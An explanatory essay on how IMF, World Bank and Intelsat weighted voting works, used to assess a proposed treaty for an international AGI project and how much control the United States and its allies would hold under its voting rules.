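# IMF and World Bank weighted voting as a model for governing an international AGI project

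## How do votes follow money at the IMF and the World Bank, and what can the United States block?

Governments designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank together at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends for development. In both, members that put in more money have more votes. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have proposed votes of this kind for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do. Their main template is the satellite organisation Intelsat, but the IMF and the World Bank have tied votes to contributions for eighty years, with the United States as the largest contributor throughout.

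Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, here according to what they contribute or use. A member's vote share is its percentage of all the votes. Many organisations require a supermajority for important decisions, which is a set share above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. This makes it possible to have a blocking minority, a vote share too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one. Control is the ability to pass a decision without any other member's vote. The United States has never had control of the IMF, but from the start it has had a blocking minority over some of the largest decisions.

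### The bargain of 1944

Harry Dexter White, chief international economist at the US Treasury in 1942–44, drafted the American blueprint (IMF 1998). He wanted votes to depend only partly on subscriptions. Votes "strictly proportionate to the value of the subscription", he argued, would let one or two powers control the Fund, and few other countries would then want to join. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith 2021) quotes the passage on a slide without a date. White must have written it during the planning years, since he was arguing about a rule that the 1944 conference settled, most likely in his preliminary draft of April 1942.

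White's remedy was the basic vote, which every member receives in equal number whatever it contributes. According to Gianaris (1990), in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank*, the United States proposed 100 basic votes per member plus one vote for each $1 million of quota, the sum the Fund assigns to each member. The conference settled on 250 basic votes plus one for each $100,000. Although the final rule gave each member more basic votes, it favored small countries less, because those votes equaled the votes from only $25 million of quota, compared with $100 million under the American proposal.

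Some delegations wanted no basic votes at the Bank, arguing that shareholders in an ordinary bank have votes in proportion to their shares. They gave way a few days before the conference ended, and the Bank adopted the Fund's system. The United States began with about 33% of the votes in the Fund and 35% in the Bank, and the United Kingdom with about half those percentages.

The two governments also disagreed about majorities. White proposed requiring 80% of the votes for many decisions, so that the United States could block what it disliked, and offered to cap any member's share of the votes at 25%, probably to soften the objections. John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, preferred simple majorities and thought the subject overrated, because an organisation that voted about everything would soon break down. The compromise kept special majorities for a limited list of decisions, including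 changes in quotas, which needed four fifths of the votes.

The basis for the original quotas was not purely scientific. In April 1943 White asked Raymond Mikesell, a Treasury economist, for a formula based on gold and dollar holdings, national income and foreign trade, but did not tell him how to weight them. *The Governance* (2024), a paper from the Group of Twenty-Four developing countries, relays this account and adds the common view that politics determined the quotas of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China.

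### Counting votes today

A member's quota still determines the subscription it must pay and most of its votes, and it also governs how much the member can borrow. The Fund denominates quotas in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), its unit of account, whose value follows a basket of major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.34 in December 2023. Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which a 2008 reform fixed at 5.502% of all votes.

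The arithmetic runs as follows. Total quotas of about SDR 476.4 billion produce 4.764 million votes. These make up the other 94.498% of the total, so the total is 4.764 million ÷ 0.94498, or about 5.041 million. That leaves some 277,400 basic votes, which come to 1,452 for each of the 191 members. Subtracting them from the totals that Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, lists for each country gives this breakdown:

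| Member | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Japan | 308,205 | 1,452 | 309,657 | 6.14% |
| China | 304,829 | 1,452 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Tuvalu | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

The American quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the American vote is only 563 times Tuvalu's. Basic votes greatly increase Tuvalu's share of votes relative to its quota, while reducing the American share by less than one percentage point. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that the United States has 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes.

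Before 2008, the correction shrank with every increase in the Fund's resources, because quotas grew while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. *A New Voting Structure for the IMF* (2024) describes the same dilution at the Bank, and repeated, fruitless complaints from developing countries. If the number were still 250, basic votes would now make up about 1% of the IMF's total and Tuvalu would have 275 votes. A fixed percentage prevents this dilution. If an organisation expects to raise much more capital and its founders want small members to keep some voting power, the treaty should fix basic votes as a percentage of the total rather than as a number per member.

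An IMF member cannot buy more votes just by offering to contribute more, because any change in quotas needs 85% of all votes. According to the IMF, the formula that guides the size of quotas gives a weight of 50% to GDP, 30% to openness to trade and finance, 15% to economic variability and 5% to reserves, and then compresses the differences between members. Members negotiate the actual quotas, which differ from the formula's results, sometimes by a lot. Both a member's contribution and its votes therefore follow from an agreed ranking of economies. In a project that gave votes in return for investment, the contributions would come first and determine the ranking.

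One IMF rule ties votes to money actually lent. On two kinds of decision, both about members' access to the Fund's resources, a country gains one vote for each SDR 400,000 of its currency that other members have drawn, on balance, and loses one for each SDR 400,000 it has drawn itself. The United States asked for this in 1944, when it expected to be the creditor, and wanted a steeper adjustment than it got. Other delegations objected that the rule would punish members for using the Fund. The adjustment has hardly mattered. Gianaris notes that only one formal vote had required it up to mid-1971.

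The World Bank allocates votes much as the Fund does. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, gives members basic votes, which together make up 5.55% of the total, plus one vote for each share of capital they hold. The World Bank's *United States* page puts the American share of votes at 16.05% in the main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, in April 2026. The Bank's other arms have separate vote counts, and the United States has 16.96% in the one that invests in private firms and 9.56% in the one that lends to the poorest countries.

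The World Bank's main arm decides most matters by a majority of votes cast. A capital increase requires three quarters of all votes, and an amendment to the Articles requires three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes. The United States can therefore block an amendment alone, but it needs allies to block a capital increase. At the IMF, it can block both alone.

### What 16.5% can stop

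The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* describes a simple majority for loans and most policy, and a requirement of 70% or 85% for major decisions. With the examples that Gianaris gives, the scheme looks like this:

| Votes needed | Decisions | The United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes cast | Loans, most policies | Can neither pass nor block |
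| 70% of all votes | Charges on IMF credit, interest on SDR holdings | Can neither pass nor block |
| 85% of all votes | Quota changes, new allocations of SDRs, amendments to the Articles | Cannot pass, can block |

The other members together hold 83.51% of the vote, which is enough for a decision that requires 70% but about 1.5 points short for one that requires 85%. The United States cannot pass anything alone with its 16.49%. Even to approve an ordinary loan, it needs about another 33.5 points from other members if everyone votes.

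No other single country can block a decision that needs 85% of the votes, but small groups can. Japan, Germany and France together hold 15.48%, which is enough. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.15%, which is just too little. A simple majority is a majority of votes cast, whereas the 85% is a share of all members' votes, so a government that fails to respond when 85% is required has in effect voted no.

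The United States still has an advantage on simple-majority decisions because of its large vote share. Malis and colleagues show that if α is the leading country's vote share, a proposal it supports needs (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of everyone else's votes to pass, and a proposal it opposes needs 1/(2 − 2α). At the American share of 16.49%, those come to about 40% and 60%.

Formal votes are rare, much as Keynes hoped. Gianaris counts thirty in the IMF up to mid-1971, twenty-five of them before 1954. The chair of the Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, ordinarily judges what the directors agree on without calling a vote. But the directors know how many votes each of them has, so their consensus is unlikely to stray far from the balance of votes. Directors with smaller shares each represent a group of countries, and the group made up of Ethiopia and sixteen other African members has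 1.40% of the votes.

The IMF originally required four fifths of the votes to change quotas. Gold's *Amendment of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* records that in 1968 an amendment needed acceptance by three fifths of the members with four fifths of the votes. A country needs more than 20% of the votes to block a decision at the four-fifths threshold. In the 1970s the United States agreed to let its quota share fall below 20% to make room for oil exporters. In exchange, by Gianaris's account, other members extended the 85% requirement to all "political" decisions, about thirty types in all. By 1990 the American vote share was 19.1%, which would have been too small for a veto under the old threshold.

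So members raised the required majority as the American share fell, as part of an explicit trade. The 85% rule already covered some decisions, and the deal extended it to more. The Bank's members made the same change to their amendment rule in 1989. This is perhaps the most useful episode in this history for anyone designing a new organisation, because it shows that fixing the threshold and letting a country's share decline is not a reliable way to phase out its veto. The country about to lose its veto can refuse the reform that would end it, and can ask for a higher threshold in return for its consent.

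### Vote share and voting power

A vote share can be a poor guide to influence. If three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51 to pass, the member with 49 votes has no more influence than the member with 1. Either can form a majority with the largest member, and neither can pass a decision without it.

The Banzhaf index measures voting power, meaning how often a member's vote can change the outcome. The calculation starts with every possible coalition, or set of members voting yes, and keeps those that win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's vote. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

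In the example, three coalitions win: 50 + 49, 50 + 1, and all three members together. The member with 50 is critical in all three coalitions, the member with 49 only in the first, and the member with 1 only in the second. They are therefore critical 3, 1 and 1 times out of a total of 5, which gives indices of 60%, 20% and 20%.

Petróczy ran this calculation for all 191 members of the IMF's senior body, the Board of Governors, where each country has one governor. The United States has 16.49% of the votes but, at a 50% threshold, 23.26% of the voting power. The other large members all have slightly less voting power than their vote shares, with Japan at 5.54% of the voting power and China at 5.49%. A large bloc facing many small ones decides the outcome more often than its size suggests, because the small blocs' votes tend to cancel out.

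When a decision requires 85% of the votes, the American power index drops to 2.91%, level with Japan, China and Germany. Only the United States can block the Fund's largest decisions alone, so the equal scores do not mean that it has no more power over them than Germany.

The problem with the index is that it treats all 2^191 possible coalitions as equally likely. Very few of these coalitions hold 85% of the votes, and most that do only barely reach it. Removing Japan from one of them nearly always drops it below 85%, just as removing the United States would, so the two countries are critical almost equally often. In practice, proposals reach the governors after long negotiation and with most of the membership behind them, so the important question is whether a single holdout can block them. Japan can't, because the other members together hold 93.86% of the votes.

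The index is also a share of a fixed total, so a member's figure falls when other members gain the power to block. If the threshold in the three-member example rises from 51 to 99, the largest member can still block any decision, but its index falls from 60% to 50% because the member with 49 votes can now do the same.

The figures for 50% are more informative, though they also don't account for alliances. Petróczy suggests moving the threshold, which is usually easier to change than the votes. At 58%, the American index would be 16.94%, very close to its vote share. But fewer proposals could pass, because about 26% of possible coalitions would win at 58%, compared with roughly half at 50%.

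### Changing the weights

A change in quotas needs 85% of the vote, so the United States can veto any reduction in its own voting weight. In practice, Congress holds much of that veto and can block a change by not acting on it.

In December 2010 the governors approved a package that doubled total quotas and shifted shares towards faster-growing economies. The quota increase formally required only 70% consent, but the package also depended on amendments to the Articles, which raised the effective threshold to 85%, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). The IMF says the last amendment came into force on 26 January 2016. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* attributes the delay largely to the US executive and Congress, which took five years to agree. The reform reduced the American vote share by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 16.75%.

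The next increase has followed a similar path. In December 2023 governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% rise in every member's quota. The American governor must have been among them, since the other members together hold only 83.51%. But the increase takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas have consented in writing, and members other than the United States hold only 82.58%. The first deadline for consent was November 2024. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) extended it again, to 15 November 2026.

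Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that the US spending bill passed that March left out the increase, and that the request reappeared deep in an appendix to the president's next budget. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress.

This delay is odd because the United States has little to lose from the increase. The increase is proportional, so vote shares would stay the same and the United States would keep its veto. It would not require new spending, since most of the money would move from a separate crisis facility to which the United States already contributes. The increase seems more likely to be stalled because it is a low priority for legislators than because the United States is defending its voting weight.

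Members have yet to settle the contested question of how to redistribute quotas. They could not agree in 2023 and left it, along with a new formula, to the following review. Lawder describes the aim as giving more votes to large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Bessent accepts that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy and wants a new formula before any realignment, but he did not say in April what it should contain. Any agreement will need 85% of the votes.

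## How did Intelsat give the United States a majority while leaving its allies a say?

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built and owned the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its founding treaty of August 1964 listed nineteen prospective members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and fifteen European states, including Vatican City. Each member's agreed share of the cost also set its share of ownership and, at first, its share of the votes. Intelsat is a closer parallel than the IMF to a joint technology project because its members pooled money to develop something new and expected a return. MacAskill and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

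### Why the United States wanted partners

In early 1964 only the United States had launched a communications satellite, and the US State Department judged in its *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) that Europe was at least several years from launching one with its own rockets. The United States also had the money. In 1962 Congress had provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to set up a global system with other countries, and in June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, as much as the treaty's estimate of the whole system's cost. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

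Some American officials wanted to build the satellites and simply let other countries use them, according to William Gilbert Carter, who worked on the negotiations at the State Department (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, 1985). He saw COMSAT's $200 million as partly a negotiating ploy, since it let the company tell the British that it did not need their money.

The United States wanted a joint project mainly because of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, but the United States was ahead in satellite communications and wanted credit around the world for sharing them. According to Forethought, the US government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own network, serving only rich countries. Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System under the INTELSAT Agreements*,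 adds that foreign participation could ease suspicions of an American monopoly and discourage rival systems.

The United States also had a more practical reason to give its allies a say, because an international telephone service needs other countries to connect to. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let someone else build them. Carter said that the Americans chose their first negotiating partners by asking whose participation the system needed to be economically viable. Forethought is right that no ally forced the United States into a joint project, and it could have built the satellites alone, but it needed its allies' cooperation to run a profitable international telephone service.

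The Americans kept the talks out of the United Nations, where each country would have had one vote. COMSAT preferred to deal with the European countries one at a time, but they refused. Their chief negotiator, Egidio Ortona, wrote in March 1964 that they were "determined to negotiate in common", according to papers published by the US State Department. The United States in turn insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

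### Votes from telephone traffic

Intelsat based each member's share on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share further by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

As with the IMF's formula, whoever chose the measure of contribution largely chose the distribution of votes. Soviet officials noticed this, and at talks in Geneva in June 1964 they questioned an American majority based on telephone traffic with little regard to television, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The American delegation replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

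The United States began with a 61.0% share, according to the treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The nineteen shares listed there add up to exactly 100. The treaty let newcomers take at most 17% between them and reduced every founder's share in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6%. Forethought correctly concludes that the majority was safe, and gives a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but it puts the opening share at 60.1%, which is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. With an opening share of 60.1%, the American share could have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

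| Members | Votes at the start (%) | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Members voted in a committee, where a seat required at least 1.5% of the votes. Members with less had to combine their votes to get one. The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States controlled those decisions.

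However, the United States could not hold a meeting alone. A meeting was valid only if the members present had a combined share of the vote at least 8.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which at the start meant 69.5% of all votes. If every European member had stayed away, the United States could still have held a meeting, but only if Canada, Australia and Japan all came.

### A contested decision

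The treaty required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches, charges for using the satellites and the type of satellite system. The United States started with 61% of the votes, so these decisions initially needed 73.5%.

Suppose COMSAT wanted to award a large contract for the first global system to an American firm, and all the Europeans objected. With the support of Canada (3.75%), Australia (2.75%) and Japan (2%), the United States would have had 69.5% of the vote, four points short of what it needed. It could have made up the difference by winning over Britain, France or West Germany, or Italy and Switzerland together. The Europeans held 30.5% between them, so they could have stopped the contract if they stayed united.

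But a united Europe could not block the United States for long. If the committee had not approved a budget item, a contract, a launch or the type of satellite for the global system within sixty days, the support the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 69.5% then required, so they could have passed a contract on their own. With only Britain's 8.4 points, the United States would have been a tenth of a point short. The negotiators seem to have chosen the figure with care, since it prevented a united Europe from blocking the system indefinitely but still required the United States to win over more than one ally.

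This fallback applied only to the early phases of the programme, up to basic global coverage. After that, decisions needed the full 12.5 points however long the committee argued. Europe's protection still weakened as membership grew, because the margin stayed at 12.5 points while newcomers brought votes of their own. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4% of the total, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points without European votes.

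The allies held only 39% of the votes between them at the start and could never reach 50%, so they could not pass anything themselves. They could, however, refuse an American proposal and wait for a better one. The power to refuse mattered more because COMSAT, which cast the American majority vote, also managed the system for all the members and so wrote most of the proposals. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and, under the committee's general supervision, chose the contractors. Contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval, but COMSAT still evaluated the bids and made the recommendation.

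Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously. The rules may still have mattered, since COMSAT had reason to avoid proposals that the Europeans would block. But because few votes were contested, there is little direct evidence of how well the allies' protections worked when members seriously disagreed.

### Early control in return for renegotiation

The Europeans accepted these terms because the terms were temporary. By Carter's account, the Europeans feared permanent domination by American technology, and their industries wanted time to catch up. The Americans proposed calling the agreements "interim" so that the Europeans could expect another chance when they were stronger. Asked why the United States made this concession, Carter said it was "to get agreement". He added that COMSAT hoped to keep a major role by doing the job well.

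The State Department's paper shows that the Americans understood the trade in advance. The department wrote that American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and technology. It also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the later organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim system.

The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States then to call a conference within three months. The new arrangements were to give all members an opportunity to help determine general policy. Their target date was January 1970, but the interim agreement would stay in force until they took effect, so any delay would prolong the American majority.

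The conference opened on time, in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the definitive agreements came into force in February 1973, three years late.

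The new rules ended American control by capping the United States' vote at 40%, however much it used the system. COMSAT began to hand over the management, a process that lasted until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the United States had opposed. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the requirement for substantive decisions under the new rules as two thirds. By itself, that requirement would let a member with 40% of the votes block a decision but not pass one.

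The United States gave up its majority at Intelsat late, but much as it had agreed to do. By then it had made the early decisions that mattered most to it. At the IMF, by contrast, it got the 85% rule applied more widely as its own share fell.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered all the continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. This was only five years after the agreement, although the treaty's target had been late 1967. A rival Soviet system did not appear until 1971 and stayed small. The voting rules only partly explain Intelsat's success. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the governments signed anything, and from 1965 the United States refused to launch communications satellites for anyone outside Intelsat.

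Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic satellites began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the cuts to poor ones, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. After the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to support the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

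### A majority and a veto

The United States has only a blocking minority at the IMF, but in Intelsat's first years it controlled ordinary decisions and could block all others. The IMF's 85% rule protects the United States from being outvoted, while Intelsat's supermajority required an extra 12.5 points so that the United States could not pass the decisions it covered without support from other members.

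Even for the most protected decisions, the United States needed far less support from other members at Intelsat than it does at the IMF. To pass such a decision at Intelsat in 1964, it needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 points, about a third of their votes. To pass an IMF decision that requires 85%, it needs about 82% of the other members' votes. The allies had a real say at Intelsat, but only as long as most of them voted together.

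MacAskill and Hadshar infer that a similar arrangement could suit an AGI project, because the leading country would keep primary control and its allies would have meaningful influence. They regard Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and argue that both the United States and its allies did better than if the United States had acted alone. To reach agreement quickly, they recommend starting with a few allies and leaving the hardest questions for a later treaty, as Intelsat did. The Intelsat agreement was signed two years after the American law.

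Their last lesson is that founding a joint project gives governments a chance to steer the technology. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which moved across the sky and needed expensive tracking stations. The US government wanted synchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth and need simpler stations that poorer countries could afford. The government got its way, but Carter gave much of the credit to a demonstration at a 1963 conference in Geneva, before any agreement existed. Delegates there spoke by synchronous satellite to their ambassadors in New York and found the line perfectly good. This suggests that governments can steer a technology without first setting up a joint organisation.

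MacAskill and Hadshar present Intelsat as a promising model if governments decide to centralise AGI development. They do not claim that an international AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In March 2025, they left open how to weight the votes and which decisions should need a supermajority.

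## What would the United States control under the Intelsat for AGI proposal?

MacAskill proposed specific numbers for the idea in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the proposed organisation Intelsat for AGI. The note is work in progress, and he did not then plan to pursue this line of research further. He expected many of the details to be wrong, and made them concrete so that others could criticise them.

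MacAskill tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable. But he says in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that using AI systems to do AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will have ordinary commercial reasons to make their systems safe.

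*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026), which introduces the Intelsat for AGI proposal and related notes, suggests giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States run everything else. MacAskill hopes this would make the plan acceptable to the US government and keep bureaucracy from slowing it down, while preserving most of the benefits of an international project.

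### Members and shares

Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it more likely that China will join. Taiwan and China could both buy equity later as non-founding members, and so could companies.

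Members would invest in the project, own equity in proportion and receive a share of the profits. Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Buyers among non-founding members | 23% | Countries only |

To be in good standing, a country must not have trained very large AI models without the project's permission or attacked the project's members. These countries would share half of their 10% equally and the other half by population. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity, but it lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so this 10% may carry no votes.

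MacAskill does not say how the other eight founders would divide their 15%. Equal shares would give each just under 1.9%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%, too little for a seat on the governing board, which requires more than 1% of the investment. Unlike Intelsat's rules, MacAskill's proposal does not let small members combine their votes to reach the minimum.

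New members reduced the American share of Intelsat. Under MacAskill's plan, new members would buy from the 23% of equity set aside for them, so the United States would keep its 52% however many countries joined.

### Decisions the United States could make alone

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. The other members would have at most 48% of the vote combined, so they could not change the outcome of these decisions. Their voting power for such decisions, as measured by the Banzhaf index, would be zero, and that of the United States would be 100%.

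The United States would have far more power under Intelsat for AGI than its veto gives it at the IMF. It could pass any ordinary decision and block any decision at all. MacAskill acknowledges this and counts it as an advantage because it makes the plan more feasible and decisions faster.

Everything therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty lists nine kinds:

- which company builds the AI
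- limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a willing member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

A supermajority must also approve a policy on the safety measures required as the AI becomes more capable.

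The list omits budgets and the prices that users pay, although Intelsat protected both. It also omits decisions to start, enlarge or pause a training run, which is surprising because one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a single project is that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Unless the safety policy settled the matter, the United States could decide alone whether to slow down.

The United States could also control much of the AI development in other member countries. Members would promise not to train models with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^27 arithmetic operations, without the project's approval. Neither approving a model nor changing the limit is on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently refuse permission to a British company and grant it to an American one.

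The draft also does not define "deploy". A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, including to build the next model. If internal use does not count as deployment, the United States could authorise it by a simple majority.

Internal use for AI research could be a model's most important use. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note from Forethought, argues that AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and so give the project power over every other country. The project would then be a world government in practice, and the crucial decisions might all come before any public release. A treaty of this kind should list internal use of a model for AI research as a major decision and specify who settles disputes about which decisions are major.

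### Two thirds of which votes?

A major decision needs two thirds of the votes. If all equity carries votes, the United States has 52 of the 66.7 points required. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, enough to supply the remaining 14.7 with a third of a point to spare. No major decision can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48 points.

The 14.7 points are 31% of the votes held by other members. By this measure, MacAskill's supermajority would constrain the United States about as much as Intelsat's 12.5-point rule did, and far less than the IMF's 85% rule does.

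But companies and individuals can buy equity without getting votes, and the note leaves it unclear whether their equity still counts towards the total. It also doesn't explain how to treat equity that nobody has bought yet. If non-voting equity drops out of the total, the American share of the vote rises:

| Equity that carries votes | Total points | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
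|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All but 11.5 points held by companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| All but the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |
| Founding members' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | 0 |

If companies held more than 22 points, the United States alone would have more than two thirds of the votes. At 23 points, it would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make any decision without anyone else's agreement.

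Companies may never buy so much. But the project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, and none of it would carry votes before the first sale. If unsold equity does not count toward the total, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes. It could then act alone to choose the company that builds the AI and approve the first limits on the AI's behaviour, before any non-founding member had bought a share.

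If the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes either, the United States would start with 77.6%. Other countries would have to buy 11 percentage points to reduce the US share to two thirds. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. In a project that expensive, 11 points would cost at least $110 billion.

The treaty could instead require two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. Equity held by companies would then have the same effect as a vote against every major decision. If companies owned the whole 23% and the countries in good standing had no votes, the nine founders would hold 67% of the equity and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision.

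With the same owners and the same two-thirds rule, the United States could either decide everything alone or need the consent of almost every ally, depending on which of the two ways of counting is used. That choice matters more than the exact size of the American share, and a treaty would have to specify it.

### The missing founders' clause

In both the proposal's summary and its detailed table, a major decision also needs agreement from two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. MacAskill gives no reason for the difference, and it may be an oversight.

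The founders' clause may be the main check on the United States, because it counts countries instead of equity. The United States would always need five of the other eight founders to pass a major decision, regardless of how much equity companies had bought or how the treaty counted it. Any four founders could block a major decision, so the four chip-making countries could do so together. The five founders from the Five Eyes would need at least one of those four to reach the required six.

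Without the clause, the United States would not need its closest allies to pass a major decision. Even if all equity carried votes, it could get the 14.7 points it needs from the 33 that founders do not own. A single rich country could supply them by buying most of the equity for sale. In principle that country could be China, which MacAskill wants to encourage to join, and the two could then pass a major decision against all eight other founders.

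The omission matters most for amendments, because under the draft treaty members with two thirds of the votes can amend it. If the United States started with 67.5%, it could shorten the list of major decisions or rewrite the voting rules on its own. With the founders' clause, it would need five other founders to agree to amendments as well.

Other organisations already count members as well as votes. The World Bank's main arm does so for amendments, and Forethought's survey of voting rules lists two more examples. To amend its articles, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries needs the support of three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, passes many decisions with the support of at least 55% of its members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

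A footnote to the companion note, in the version posted online as *thoughts on agi and world government*, gives a simple model of how much the clause could matter. The model assumes that the leader of any democratic country has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and that n leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that all n want to is then 0.2 to the power n, or 0.16% for four countries.

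The number of countries that must cooperate depends on the voting rule. If the United States had two thirds of the votes and there were no founders' clause, it could act alone, and the risk would be the full 20%. If it needed one other large shareholder, two countries would have to cooperate, and the risk would be 4%. With the clause, six countries would have to cooperate, and the risk would be about 0.006%.

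The last figure is much too low to take literally. The model assumes that leaders' intentions are independent, but the same political movement can win elections in several countries, and a powerful country can pressure its weaker allies. The model also covers only major decisions. For ordinary decisions, n is 1 whatever the treaty requires of the founders, so an American president who wanted to misuse the project would already control its budget and training runs. Requiring five more governments to agree should still greatly reduce the risk, but the draft treaty omits that requirement.

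### Why weight the votes, and why fix the weights?

The companion note also argues that votes should be weighted and fixed. Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly, and claims only that the possibility of a world government makes such features more desirable.

One argument for weighted voting is that giving each country one vote seems arbitrary and undemocratic, since around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighted votes would also make the project easier for the United States to accept.

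If each person had one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take over. After AGI, populations could grow very quickly, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Fixed votes would prevent such a takeover.

MacAskill's rule ties votes to equity, so the argument about population does not directly support it, but similar reasoning applies to money. After AGI, one country's economy might grow much faster than the others, and that country could buy control if it could keep buying equity. The draft treaty limits this by fixing the founders' shares and letting only non-founding members buy the remaining 23%.

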